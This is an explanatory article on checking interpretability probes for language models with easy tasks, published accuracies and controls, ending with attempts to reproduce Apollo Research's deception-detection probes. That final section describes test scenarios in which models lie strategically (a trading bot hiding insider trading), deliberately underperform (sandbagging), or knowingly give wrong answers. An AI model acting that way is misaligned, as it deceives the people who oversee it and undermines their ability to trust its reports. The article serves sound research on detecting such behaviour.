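# Checking interpretability probes against easy tasks and published accuracies

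## What is a probe, and why test its code on a task with a known answer?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether those activations carry information about some property of the input. In a language model, the property might be whether a statement is true or whether a sentence is grammatical. The network's own weights stay fixed while researchers train the probe. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Probing has since become a standard tool for studying language models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares probe designs meant for use in a commercial language model.

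Getting from a dataset to a probe's accuracy takes a lot of code, and many mistakes in that code don't stop the program from printing a number. So before using a probe to study a new question, a careful researcher runs the same code on a task where the accuracy is roughly known in advance, such as an easy multiple-choice test or a dataset for which a paper has published an accuracy. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, mishajw used both kinds of check on probes for truth.

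### From a question to a score

A question in the style of ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice benchmark of grade-school science, might be "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?", with "carbon dioxide" and "helium" among the candidate answers. The researcher puts the question and one candidate into a template. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) used a template for ARC that tells the model to consider whether the answer is correct, then ends with the unfinished sentence "The probability of the answer being correct is". The text with "carbon dioxide" becomes an example labeled 1, and the text with "helium" becomes an example labeled 0.

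A tokenizer splits each example into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Every layer reads from a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and adds something to it. An activation is this vector for one token after one layer. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, which has 40 layers, each activation is several thousand numbers long, and a 50-token prompt produces 2,000 of them. The researcher has to choose which ones to give the probe.

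Probes usually read the last token at a single layer. In models of this type, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. The model is also about to produce its next word there, which is the reason Zou and colleagues give for reading that position. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) also uses the last prompt token. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), the last token is generally a punctuation mark, and the probe reads either one layer or all the layers joined end to end. The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* scores every token and takes the mean. A pooling rule turns many tokens into one vector or one score per example, and two pipelines that differ only in their pooling rule can return different accuracies.

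What remains is one vector x per example. A linear probe has a weight for each number in x, collected in a vector w, and a constant b called the bias. It computes the score

s = w·x + b

where w·x means multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding up the products. Suppose for the sake of arithmetic that an activation had three numbers, that w = (0.4, 0.3, −0.2) and that b = −0.1. If the "carbon dioxide" example gives x = (2, −1, 0.5), its score is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3. If "helium" gives (−1, 0.5, 1), its score is −0.4 + 0.15 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.55. With the threshold at zero, the probe labels the first candidate correct and the second incorrect, and gets both right.

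Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly. It means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would reach, which is 50% when right and wrong candidates are equally common but 25% when the task is to pick the best of four answers. Another common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it needs no threshold. The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, and three wrong ones score 0.1, −0.3 and −0.55. With a threshold of zero, the probe labels four of the six correctly, so its accuracy is 67%. The correct answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.89. Adding 1 to the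 probe's bias raises every score above zero, which lowers the accuracy to 50% but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

The pipeline consists of the dataset, the prompt, the model, the extraction of activations, and the fitting and scoring of the probe.

### Where the weights come from

Researchers fit w and b on one set of examples, the training set, and measure accuracy on another, the test set. The separation matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred examples. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features could overfit in this way, which would make its readings meaningless. *How well do truth probes generalise?* trains each probe on 400 questions and tests it on 2,000 different ones, or fewer where the dataset is small. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on a random 80% of a dataset of true and false statements and,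 when testing on the same dataset, used the remaining 20%.

A supervised probe uses the labels to find w, while an unsupervised probe finds w from the activations alone. One reason to use an unsupervised probe is the concern that labels teach the probe what humans would call correct rather than what the model represents as correct. Three methods are common in the literature on truth probes.

*Logistic regression* is supervised. It converts the score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the 0.3 above becomes 0.57. It then chooses w and b to make the true labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

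*Difference-in-means* is also supervised, but it involves no optimisation. Its direction w is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. The threshold can go halfway between the two averages projected onto w, as in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). Because w depends only on the two averages, logistic regression can separate the classes better when something other than their averages distinguishes them, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out.

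*Linear Artificial Tomography*, or LAT, is an unsupervised method from Zou and colleagues. It pairs prompts, often at random, and subtracts one activation from the other in each pair. It then rescales the differences to a common size and uses their first principal component, the direction along which they vary the most, as w. A principal component has no built-in sign, so LAT still uses a few labels to decide which end of the direction counts as "correct".

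(Another unsupervised method, Contrast-Consistent Search or CCS, looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers.)

### What a low score can mean

Suppose a probe for some new property has an accuracy of 54%, where chance is 50%. We can't tell from the accuracy alone whether the code is broken, the method is too weak to detect the property, or the model doesn't represent the property, at least not at that layer and token.

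Probing code can easily have bugs that produce wrong results without causing an error. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) calls these silent bugs and distinguishes them from crash bugs, which end in an exception, a hang or a memory error. For example, if the code reads the activation of a padding token at the end of the prompt, or matches the labels to the wrong rows, the probe will still train and the script will still report an accuracy.

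Ordinary software tests compare a program's output with the right output, so they are less helpful for deep learning code, where, as Gwardys (2026) points out in *torchtest2*, nobody knows the right output. His tool runs 18 generic checks on a network before training, such as whether one example's output changes when another example in the batch does. It caught 78% of the bugs he planted in 191 models from architecture families he had kept out of its development. But checks of this kind could catch only 3 of 28 real bugs that other researchers had reproduced from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and only 3 of 18 silent training errors from a second collection. Gwardys studied the training of networks, not probes, so the proportions may not carry over. Still, if checking the model can't reveal most real mistakes, it makes sense to run the whole pipeline on a task with a known answer,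 which provides a right output to compare against.

A weak method is harder to recognise than a bug, since nothing is wrong with the program. A linear probe can only find a property that lies along some direction in the activations. LAT can also fail because the direction along which activations differ the most may reflect the length or topic of the text. One test is to give a stronger classifier the same activations. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* uses a small neural network with 128 hidden units, applied to the same layer as the logistic probe. A much higher AUROC for the network would mean that the linear probe was missing part of the signal.

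The remaining explanation, and the one that usually interests researchers, is that the model does not represent the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, quotes several papers that conclude directly from a low score that the information is absent from the representation or not there in a usable form. That inference is fair only after broken code and a weak method have been ruled out.

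High scores are ambiguous too. Belinkov asks what to make of a probe that scores 87.8, which can't be judged without something to compare it with. The training data may have leaked into the test set, or the probe may have learned the task itself. Belinkov describes an experiment by Hewitt and Liang in which probes had to predict randomised labels, which they could do only by memorising them. Non-linear probes did nearly as well on this task as on the real one far more often than linear probes did. The input may also be easy to classify whatever the network has learned. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers alone reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. A probe's 98% accuracy on this task therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

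### Positive and negative controls

Laboratories have long dealt with the same problem. The standard laboratory test for COVID-19, RT-PCR, repeatedly copies a chosen stretch of viral genetic material, and a dye fluoresces as the copies build up. Alongside the patients' samples, the technician runs a positive control, a well known to contain the target sequence, and a negative control, a well with water in place of a sample. If the positive control stays dark, the reagents or the machine have failed, so a dark patient sample can't rule out the virus. A bright patient sample isn't evidence of the virus if the water also lights up.

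In February 2020, within days of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first shipping its coronavirus test kit, public health laboratories reported signals in samples that contained no virus. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) later traced the causes inside the agency in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*. One of the kit's three viral targets, N3, gave a false signal in 97% of the wells without viral material, because short DNA strands in the kit stuck to one another and got copied. Another, N1, gave a false signal in 2% of them, because a synthetic template had contaminated the batch. A positive control could not have exposed either fault, since a well that contains the target is supposed to give a signal.

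A positive control for a probe is a task on which a working pipeline must succeed. Suppose the researcher runs the code on easy science questions that the model is known to answer well, and the probe does well too. This rules out broken code in the parts of the pipeline that the easy task uses, and it rules out a method too weak to find anything. The 54% is now more informative, but it still has two possible causes. The method may be too weak to detect the new property, or the model may not represent it.

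If the probe does badly on easy questions, the likely cause is the code or the method, since the model can probably answer them. Marks and Tegmark chose their statements for this reason, using ones like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which their models were very likely to classify correctly as true or false. A published accuracy helps separate the code from the method. If someone else has reached a high score with the same method, model and dataset, the method evidently works, so a low score comes from a bug or some difference in set-up.

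A negative control is a task on which the probe should fail. The simplest is to shuffle the labels before training, so that there is nothing to learn, and check that test accuracy falls to chance. If accuracy stays well above chance, something in the pipeline is leaking the answers. A negative control helps catch false high scores, but it can't alone rule out any explanation for a low score, because a pipeline so broken that it returns random numbers would also pass, with about 50% accuracy on a two-class task. A probe on an untrained copy of the model serves the same purpose, but it can score above chance, as the digit network showed, so its accuracy should be compared with that of the probe on the trained model.

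## Which easy tasks and published figures make good targets?

A positive control needs a target, which is a score that working code should reach and broken code should miss. In an appendix to *How well do truth probes generalise?*, mishajw lists the targets behind that post. It dates from February 2024 and compares eight ways of fitting a probe on 18 datasets, about 1,500 probes in all, so a bug in the shared code could have spoiled every comparison. All the activations come from Llama-2-13b-chat, a version of Llama-2 that Meta tuned for conversation. The appendix has three questions about the code:

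1. Do the probes reach 80% on ARC-Easy? mishajw thinks this "should be easily achievable", since ARC-Easy is among the easiest of the 18 datasets.
2. Do they reach about 100% on the true/false statements from *The Geometry of Truth*? mishajw cites that paper as reporting over 97% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.
3. Do they reproduce the accuracies in *Representation Engineering*? That paper fitted its probes on very few examples, so mishajw expects to exceed them.

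The 80% target is mishajw's estimate of the accuracy that correct code should reach. The other targets are measured results that other people reported from their own code and set-ups.

The post answers the three questions with charts instead of stating the accuracies in words, but its main text gives one number relevant to the second question. For each dataset, mishajw trained probes with all eight methods at ten layers, picked the best on a validation set and measured its accuracy on a test set. On the Geometry of Truth dataset of paired city statements, that accuracy was 99.3%, so at least one combination of method and layer met the target. This is good evidence that the code loads this dataset and extracts its activations properly, but much weaker evidence about the other 79 combinations.

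### The accuracies in *Representation Engineering*

Zou and colleagues tested LAT on five sets of multiple-choice questions. OpenBookQA and the two parts of ARC cover school science, CommonsenseQA covers everyday situations, and RACE contains questions about passages from English exams. The Challenge part of ARC contains the questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one based on text search and the other on which words occur together.

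For comparison, Zou and colleagues also measured few-shot accuracy, the model's own accuracy when the prompt includes a few worked examples. LAT used the same number of examples and used labels only to choose the layer and the sign. Each LAT accuracy is an average over ten trials with different examples.

| Dataset | Examples | 7B few-shot | 7B LAT | 13B few-shot | 13B LAT | 70B few-shot | 70B LAT |
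|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5 | 45.4 | 54.7 | 48.2 | 60.4 | 51.6 | 62.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 7 | 57.8 | 62.6 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 80.1 | 80.3 | 84.9 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 53.1 | 53.2 | 59.4 | 64.1 | 67.3 | 79.9 |
| RACE | 3 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 62.9 | 52.4 | 72.1 |

(All accuracies are percentages, for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.)

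For the 13B model on ARC-Easy, LAT reached 86.3% and few-shot prompting 84.9%, so mishajw's 80% threshold is five to six points lower. That seems sensible for a check meant to catch broken code. The threshold is easier to meet than this gap suggests if the probe only has to score the correct answer above one wrong answer rather than all of them.

Zou and colleagues conclude that LAT outperforms few-shot prompting on all five benchmarks, which is true of the averages over the three model sizes. But LAT does worse in two of the 15 individual comparisons, by 0.3 points with the 7B model on RACE and by 3.4 points with the 70B model on CommonsenseQA. With the 7B model, it leads by only 0.2 and 0.1 points on the two parts of ARC. So if a researcher repeats the experiment with the 7B model and LAT scores slightly below few-shot prompting, that is no reason to suspect a bug.

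### Does the target fit the replication?

mishajw chose the chat model "for parity with the source papers". But Zou and colleagues label the models in this table "LLaMA-2", and elsewhere in the paper they write "LLaMA-2-Chat", so the table probably describes the base models, before any tuning for conversation.

The same paper contains a closer target, at least for ARC-Challenge. In an experiment on misleading prompts, Zou and colleagues applied LAT to the chat models. With ordinary prompts, it reached 56.4%, 66.2% and 77.2% for the three sizes, compared with 53.2%, 64.1% and 79.9% in the table. The two experiments may differ in more than the model (one averages 15 trials and the other ten), but the gaps are only two or three points and go in both directions. They hardly matter for a check with a five-point tolerance, but they do mean that 86.3% is only an approximate target for the chat model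 on ARC-Easy.

The amount of training data differs far more. mishajw trained probes on 400 questions, while Zou and colleagues used between 3 and 25 examples. More data should help logistic regression, because it uses the labels to estimate which differences matter and a larger sample makes that estimate less noisy, but the same argument doesn't work for LAT.

Suppose two things affect the activations. Correctness adds +a along one direction for a right answer and −a for a wrong one. Answer length varies along a second, perpendicular direction with standard deviation b. If half the examples are right, and ignoring LAT's rescaling step, the difference between two randomly chosen activations has variance 2a² along the correctness direction and 2b² along the length direction. LAT picks the direction with the most variance, so given enough pairs it will pick correctness if a is larger than b,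 and length if b is larger than a.

More data therefore makes LAT more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If b is slightly larger than a, a sample of a dozen pairs will sometimes happen to vary more along the correctness direction, and an average over ten trials will include those samples. With 400 questions this rarely happens, so LAT finds length nearly every time and its accuracy falls toward chance.

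The mix of right and wrong answers also affects which direction LAT finds. If the researcher includes all four candidate answers for each question instead of one right and one wrong, only a quarter of the examples are right, and the variance along the correctness direction drops from 2a² to 1.5a². With a = 1 and b = 0.9, it drops from 2 to 1.5, which is below the variance of 1.62 along the length direction, so this change alone would make LAT switch from correctness to length.

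On ARC-Easy, an average accuracy of 86.3% from 25 examples suggests that correctness is usually the dominant direction, so it's reasonable to expect 400 questions to do at least as well. I am much less confident about OpenBookQA, where five examples gave 60.4%. That average could come from ten mediocre probes or from a mixture of good and useless ones, and the effect of more data depends on which.

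### Statements that the model can hardly get wrong

The Geometry of Truth datasets are easier than any of these benchmarks. Marks and Tegmark generated the statements from templates and took some care to remove shortcuts. In *cities*, which has 1,496 statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", each city appears in one true and one false statement. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a probe couldn't learn that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

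*Larger_than* compares two different numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. The remaining 45 numbers make 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, which is the size Marks and Tegmark give. Anyone who regenerates the dataset can check this count before running a model.

Two more datasets join pairs of city statements, one with "both … and" and the other with "either … or". In the "both" version, each half is true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so both are true half the time. In the "either" version, each half is true with probability 0.29, so at least one is true half the time. *Sp_en_trans* has 354 statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

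mishajw used these five datasets, and the target of about 100% sounds simple. However, the comparison with the paper is looser than it looks, in four ways.

The first version of *The Geometry of Truth*, from October 2023, used the original LLaMA-13B, a non-chat predecessor of Llama-2. Samuel Marks said in a comment under *How well do truth probes generalise?* that a later revision would cover Llama-2 at three sizes, but it wasn't yet public. The figure of 97% doesn't appear in the first version's text, so readers have to get the accuracies from a grid of training sets against test sets.

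*Representation Engineering* used less training data than mishajw, but Marks and Tegmark used more for two of their datasets. They trained on 80% of each dataset, which is about 1,200 statements for *cities* and nearly 1,600 for *larger_than*. mishajw's 400 questions provided less data, even if each supplied two statements. The Spanish word dataset has fewer than 400 questions.

A published accuracy may also come from a different probe than the one being checked. Marks and Tegmark call their version of difference-in-means "mass-mean probing" and use two forms of it. To test on other datasets, they scored an activation x with θ·x, where θ is the usual difference-in-means direction. To test on held-out statements from the same dataset, they used θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that vary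 a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. mishajw treats this second form as a separate method, linear discriminant analysis. The published same-dataset accuracy for mass-mean probing is therefore a target for mishajw's linear discriminant analysis, and plain difference-in-means could fall short of it even if the code has no bugs.

The most important difference is that mishajw merged each of three datasets with its opposite. The post's *cities* dataset contains both the original statements and their negations, such as "The city of Baghdad is not in China". The Spanish words dataset also includes negations, and *larger_than* includes the corresponding "smaller than" statements.

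Merging datasets makes the task harder for a linear probe. In LLaMA-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction from false to true in *cities* was roughly at right angles to the same direction in its negated version. For *larger_than* and *smaller_than*, the two directions were nearly opposite. If two datasets have directions θ₁ and θ₂, difference-in-means on an equal mixture gives w = ½(θ₁ + θ₂). When θ₁ and θ₂ have the same length and are at right angles, w lies at 45 degrees to both, and the gap between true and false along w is only 71% as large as along each dataset's own direction. When they are exactly opposite, w is zero and the probe can't separate true from false.

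LAT has another problem on merged data. Marks and Tegmark centered the original and negated statements separately before plotting them together, because otherwise the two groups would have been displaced from each other. LAT is unsupervised and looks for the largest variation, so it might well find that displacement, which reflects whether the sentence contains "not".

A probe could still reach 100% accuracy on the merged set. Marks and Tegmark favour the explanation that LLaMA-13B has a direction for truth shared by all the datasets, plus other directions that correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. Logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement could find the shared direction, but near-perfect accuracy on each half separately doesn't imply near-perfect accuracy on the merged set. Reaching it would be a better result than matching the paper, and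 a researcher whose probe falls short should try the unmerged dataset before looking for a bug.

### The model's own accuracy as a reference

Most combinations of model and dataset have no published probe accuracy. The usual substitute is the model's own accuracy. If the model answers 85% of the questions correctly, information about the right answer must be present somewhere in its activations, and a probe with 55% accuracy has probably missed it.

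A probe can be more or less accurate than the model's own answers. It may do better because the model's output depends on more than what is correct. For example, a common phrase is more probable than a rare one, and some models favour particular answer letters. Marks and Tegmark's probes did well enough, relative to the model's answers after five examples, to suggest that features other than truth influence the output. Their comparison favoured the model, because they reported its best result from five prompts and adjusted its answers so that half came out true. They used the best prompt because accuracy depended heavily on which five examples the prompt contained.

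A probe may also do worse than the model because it reads one layer, can only use a direction, and may be run on a prompt with no worked examples, whereas the model in the ARC comparison was given 25.

The larger difficulty is that a model's accuracy depends on the scoring method. Zou and colleagues scored the same Llama-2 chat models in two ways on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard method picks the candidate answer that the model assigns the highest probability. Their alternative asks the model to rate an answer's truthfulness with one of seven expressions, then computes a score from the probabilities of those expressions. The standard method gave 35.9% for the 13B model and 29.9% for the 70B model, while the alternative gave 50.3% and 59.2%.

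LAT scored between 49.6% and 54.2% for the 13B chat model, depending on the examples used to train the probe. Compared with the standard method, the probe seems to uncover knowledge that the model fails to express, but its accuracy is about the same as the alternative method's. mishajw similarly remarked that many of the probes in *How well do truth probes generalise?* do worse than prompting the model with the alternative method.

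Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. One format shows the model a question without the options and compares how probable each answer is as a continuation. Another lists all the options and asks for a letter. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) argues that ARC-Challenge looks much harder than ARC-Easy for modern models mainly because of the first format, which prevents a model from comparing the options. A model can hardly answer "Which of these is the best conductor?" without seeing the options.

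Differences in evaluation code caused public confusion in 2023, when the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models, showed unexpectedly low scores on the exam benchmark MMLU. Hugging Face reported that LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% with the leaderboard's code and 63.6% with the benchmark creators' code. The creators' code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, while the leaderboard's compared the probabilities of whole answers.

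The few-shot column in the table above follows particular conventions. For ARC, Zou and colleagues took the number of examples from that leaderboard, so 84.9% is the accuracy of Llama-2-13B in one format and not a general measure of what it knows. The LAT prompt for ARC also shows one candidate at a time. This makes a question like "Which of these is the best conductor?" hard for both the probe and the model, since "iron" on its own is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. If a probe falls well short of an accuracy that the model achieved with all the options in view, the prompt is a more likely cause than the code. The fair reference is the model's accuracy on the probe's own prompts, measured, for instance, by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after each candidate.

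### Choosing a target

First, the model must be able to answer the task's questions correctly. The easiest way to check is to prompt it with them, in more than one format if possible. OpenBookQA is a poor choice for Llama-2-13B because the model's few-shot accuracy is 48.2%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. A weak probe could therefore result from either faulty code or gaps in what the model learned.

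The labels must also be right. If 3% of the test labels are wrong, a probe that is always right scores 97%, so a target of about 100% only makes sense for a dataset with almost no label errors. Accurate labels are a strength of the Geometry of Truth statements. For instance, Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through *sp_en_trans* by hand and deleted words with several possible translations.

Marks and Tegmark give "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as an example from *cities*, labeled true. Most governments agree, but Russia has controlled the city since 2014, and a language model's training data will include claims that it is in Ukraine and claims that it is in Russia. One doubtful label hardly affects accuracy on a large dataset, but on a small one it can decide whether a probe passes. The held-out 20% of *sp_en_trans* is only 71 statements, so two mistakes give 97.2% accuracy and three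 give 95.8%.

Datasets that researchers adapted from other sources make worse targets. Marks and Tegmark separated out three of them as "uncurated", and their statements may be ambiguous or malformed. One marks "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true, which is correct in botany but not in cooking. A commenter on *How well do truth probes generalise?* raised similar complaints about TruthfulQA, some of whose answers may have become false since they were written. We don't know the highest accuracy a probe could reach on such a dataset, so we can't use it to decide whether 90% is a pass.

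A target should also be one that damaged code would miss, and for that purpose a very easy task can be too easy. Suppose a probe's scores for true and false statements follow two bell curves of the same width, with centers d standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between them, the accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its center. Now suppose some fault reduces d by a fifth, perhaps because the code reads a slightly worse layer than intended:

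| Accuracy with sound code | Accuracy with the fault | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| 86.4% | 81.1% | 5.3 |
| 59.9% | 57.9% | 2.0 |

The loss in the first row would be too small to notice. Under these assumptions, a small fault causes the greatest loss when the accuracy without the fault is about 84%. Choosing among four options would change the exact numbers, but ARC-Easy, where Llama-2-13B scores in the mid-80s, still seems better than the Geometry of Truth datasets at revealing partial damage. The Geometry of Truth datasets are better at revealing gross faults, such as labels matched to the wrong rows, because only a fault would explain a score of 60% on statements like "The city of Baghdad is in China." Running both takes little effort.

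The source of a reported figure has to describe how its authors got it. A replicator needs the exact model, the prompt, the layer, the number of training examples and how the authors chose among probes. Zou and colleagues print their prompts, so a reader can compare them with mishajw's summary, which has the prompt for all five of their datasets ending in "The probability of the answer being plausible is". Zou and colleagues used "plausible" only for CommonsenseQA, and their ARC prompt has "correct". mishajw describes the template as approximate, so the prompts used may well have been the right ones, and a reader can check them in the published code.

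ARC-Easy no longer distinguishes well between good models. According to Google's model card for Gemma 3 (2025), a family of open-weight models, the base versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters score 73.0%, 82.4%, 88.3% and 89.0% on it without worked examples. More than doubling the size of the 12-billion-parameter model adds only 0.7 points. This matters little for checking a probe, because the test only has to distinguish working code from broken code. But mishajw's 80% threshold was a guess suited to Llama-2-13b-chat, which is now an old model. It would be too strict for the smallest Gemma model and rather lenient for the largest, so researchers should base the threshold on the accuracy of the model they are probing.

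## How is a published figure reproduced, and how close is close enough?

A researcher can check a published accuracy or AUROC in several ways. The easiest is to copy the figure without running anything. The researcher can also recompute it from released scores, rerun the original code, write new code for the same model and data, or repeat the method on another model. The more of the work the researcher redoes, the more a match means, but the harder a mismatch is to explain, because more things could have caused it.

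For example, several people have tried to build on the published AUROCs for one set of deception-detection probes and got very different numbers.

### Apollo's deception probes

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., Apollo Research, 2025) describes the probes. The work used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers.

The probe's training data consists of simple facts, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Each fact appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The code inserts the fact as the model's reply instead of having the model write it, so the reply is identical in both versions and the probe can only separate them by the instruction's effect on the activations. The code ignores the last five tokens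 of the reply. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that "The blue whale is the" could still lead to a true or a false ending, so the probe has to rely on what the model intends rather than on whether the statement is true.

The probe is a logistic regression on activations from layer 22. The code standardises each input to mean zero and variance one, and penalises large weights with strength λ = 10. The probe's score for a new dialogue is its mean score over the tokens of the model's reply.

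Apollo then tested the probe on dialogues very different from the training facts. In Roleplaying, the model plays a character with a reason to lie, such as a student who put off an assignment and now needs an extension. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the insider-trading test, in which the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If the bot trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The sandbagging test is meant to detect models that deliberately underperform on multiple-choice questions. Apollo's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

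### What each kind of reproduction tests

Copying a published figure doesn't test it, and the figure easily loses its context. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) quotes Apollo's result as 0.999. Natarajan and colleagues quote it as above 0.96, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives 0.964 for Roleplaying. These figures are compatible, but a researcher who knew only the 0.999 might look for a bug after correctly reproducing the Roleplaying result.

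Copied figures cause more trouble when they are one side of a comparison. Zou and colleagues compared LAT with CCS on six datasets, using a version of DeBERTa, an older kind of language model that reads a whole text at once. LAT averaged 82% and CCS 69%. The widest gap was on COPA, a test of cause and effect, where LAT scored 90% and CCS 61%. But Zou and colleagues ran only LAT, and took the CCS accuracies from the 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues that introduced CCS. They also wrote their own prompts for LAT and read the activation at a chosen word in each prompt, such as "plausible". The 13-point difference in averages could come from the method, the prompts or the choice of word. Running CCS on the same activations would have separated the effect of the method from that of the prompts and word. If CCS had then scored 80%, most of LAT's advantage would have come from the prompts and word.

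Recomputing a figure from released scores tests the last step of the pipeline. In August 2026, an outside researcher recalculated nine published AUROCs from the probe scores Apollo had released and matched all of them exactly. This makes a typing error in the paper or a mistake in the AUROC calculation very unlikely. It is also a small positive control, because it shows that the researcher's own scoring code works and treats the right class as positive. It can't reveal earlier mistakes. If Apollo's code had read the wrong layer, the released scores would already contain the error and the nine values would still match.

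Rerunning the authors' code repeats every step from the prompts to the final number. A match shows that the release is complete and that the result doesn't depend on the authors' computer. Bajwa and Poesio make this easy by publishing their code and data and by fixing the random seed, so that a second run makes the same random choices as the first. But a match doesn't show that the code is correct, because a bug would produce the same wrong number in both runs.

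Writing new code for the same model and data is the first method that can catch a bug in the original, as long as the second programmer doesn't make the same mistake. It also tests whether the paper describes the method fully enough. Small ambiguities are common. Natarajan and colleagues drop the last five *tokens* of each fact, while Bajwa and Poesio, who also follow Apollo's design, drop the last five *words*. Dropping the last five words of "The planet Pluto was reclassified as a dwarf planet in 2006." leaves "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Dropping five tokens leaves at least one more word, since the full stop is a token too.

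Repeating the method on another model tests whether the finding generalizes, which may be what the researcher wants to know. It is a poor test of the code, because there is no published figure for the code to match. The released 70B probe can't run on a smaller Llama, because the smaller model's activations are shorter vectors.

The labels may also stop fitting when the model changes. Smith and colleagues warn that an evaluation designed for one model needs checking by hand before use on another. Their example is a dataset in which a user says that a correct answer will help them build a bioweapon, and a wrong answer from the model is labelled as deception. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so deliberately, so the label was wrong in those cases. The researcher who recomputed Apollo's AUROCs avoided this problem by giving every smaller model the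 replies that the 70B model had written. This keeps the text and labels fixed, but the smaller models never decided to deceive anyone.

### Finding where a gap comes from

Going through these methods in order helps to locate a gap, because each one changes only part of the work. Suppose a researcher gets the following AUROCs (the numbers are invented):

| What the researcher does | AUROC |
|---|---|
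| Copies the figure for the large model | 0.96 |
| Recomputes it from released scores | 0.96 |
| Reruns the released code | 0.95 |
| Writes new code for the same model and data | 0.90 |
| Runs the new code on a smaller model | 0.84 |

The table shows that 0.05 of the 0.12 gap in the last experiment appeared when the researcher switched from the released code to the new code, with the model unchanged. Someone who ran only the last experiment might blame the whole gap on the smaller model.

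The researcher can also test parts of the pipeline separately by saving the activations from the released code and fitting the new probe to them. If the AUROC goes back up to 0.95, the fitting and scoring are fine and the fault is in the new extraction code. Comparing the two sets of activations directly is better still, because two correct programs should produce nearly identical vectors for the same prompt, layer and token. One example can then reveal a difference that would take hundreds of examples to notice in the AUROC.

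If a 70-billion-parameter model is too expensive to run, the researcher can run both the released code and the new code on the same small model. This doesn't confirm the published figure, but it separates the effect of the code from the effect of the model's size.

Bajwa and Poesio used Apollo's penalty and standardisation but went straight to a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored 0.706 on Roleplaying, against Apollo's 0.964. Their 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.74, so chance doesn't explain the gap. They call the smaller model a plausible explanation and say that running their pipeline on a 70B model would test this directly.

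But much else differed. Their probe reads layer 12 of 32, 37.5% of the way through the model, while Apollo's reads a layer 27.5% of the way through. They ran the model in 8-bit precision, which stores its weights more coarsely. Their test set has 742 replies, one honest and one deceptive for each of 371 scenarios, while Apollo's release has 287 graded Roleplaying dialogues. Their instructions read "You are an honest AI assistant" and "You are a deceptive AI assistant", without Apollo's "Pretend".

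The instructions probably matter more than whether to drop five words or five tokens, so a replicator should match them first. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The instructions explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Apollo's own model, Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on which options they tried (dozens of instructions, but only three layers on Gemma), so they don't prove that changing one word of the instructions matters.

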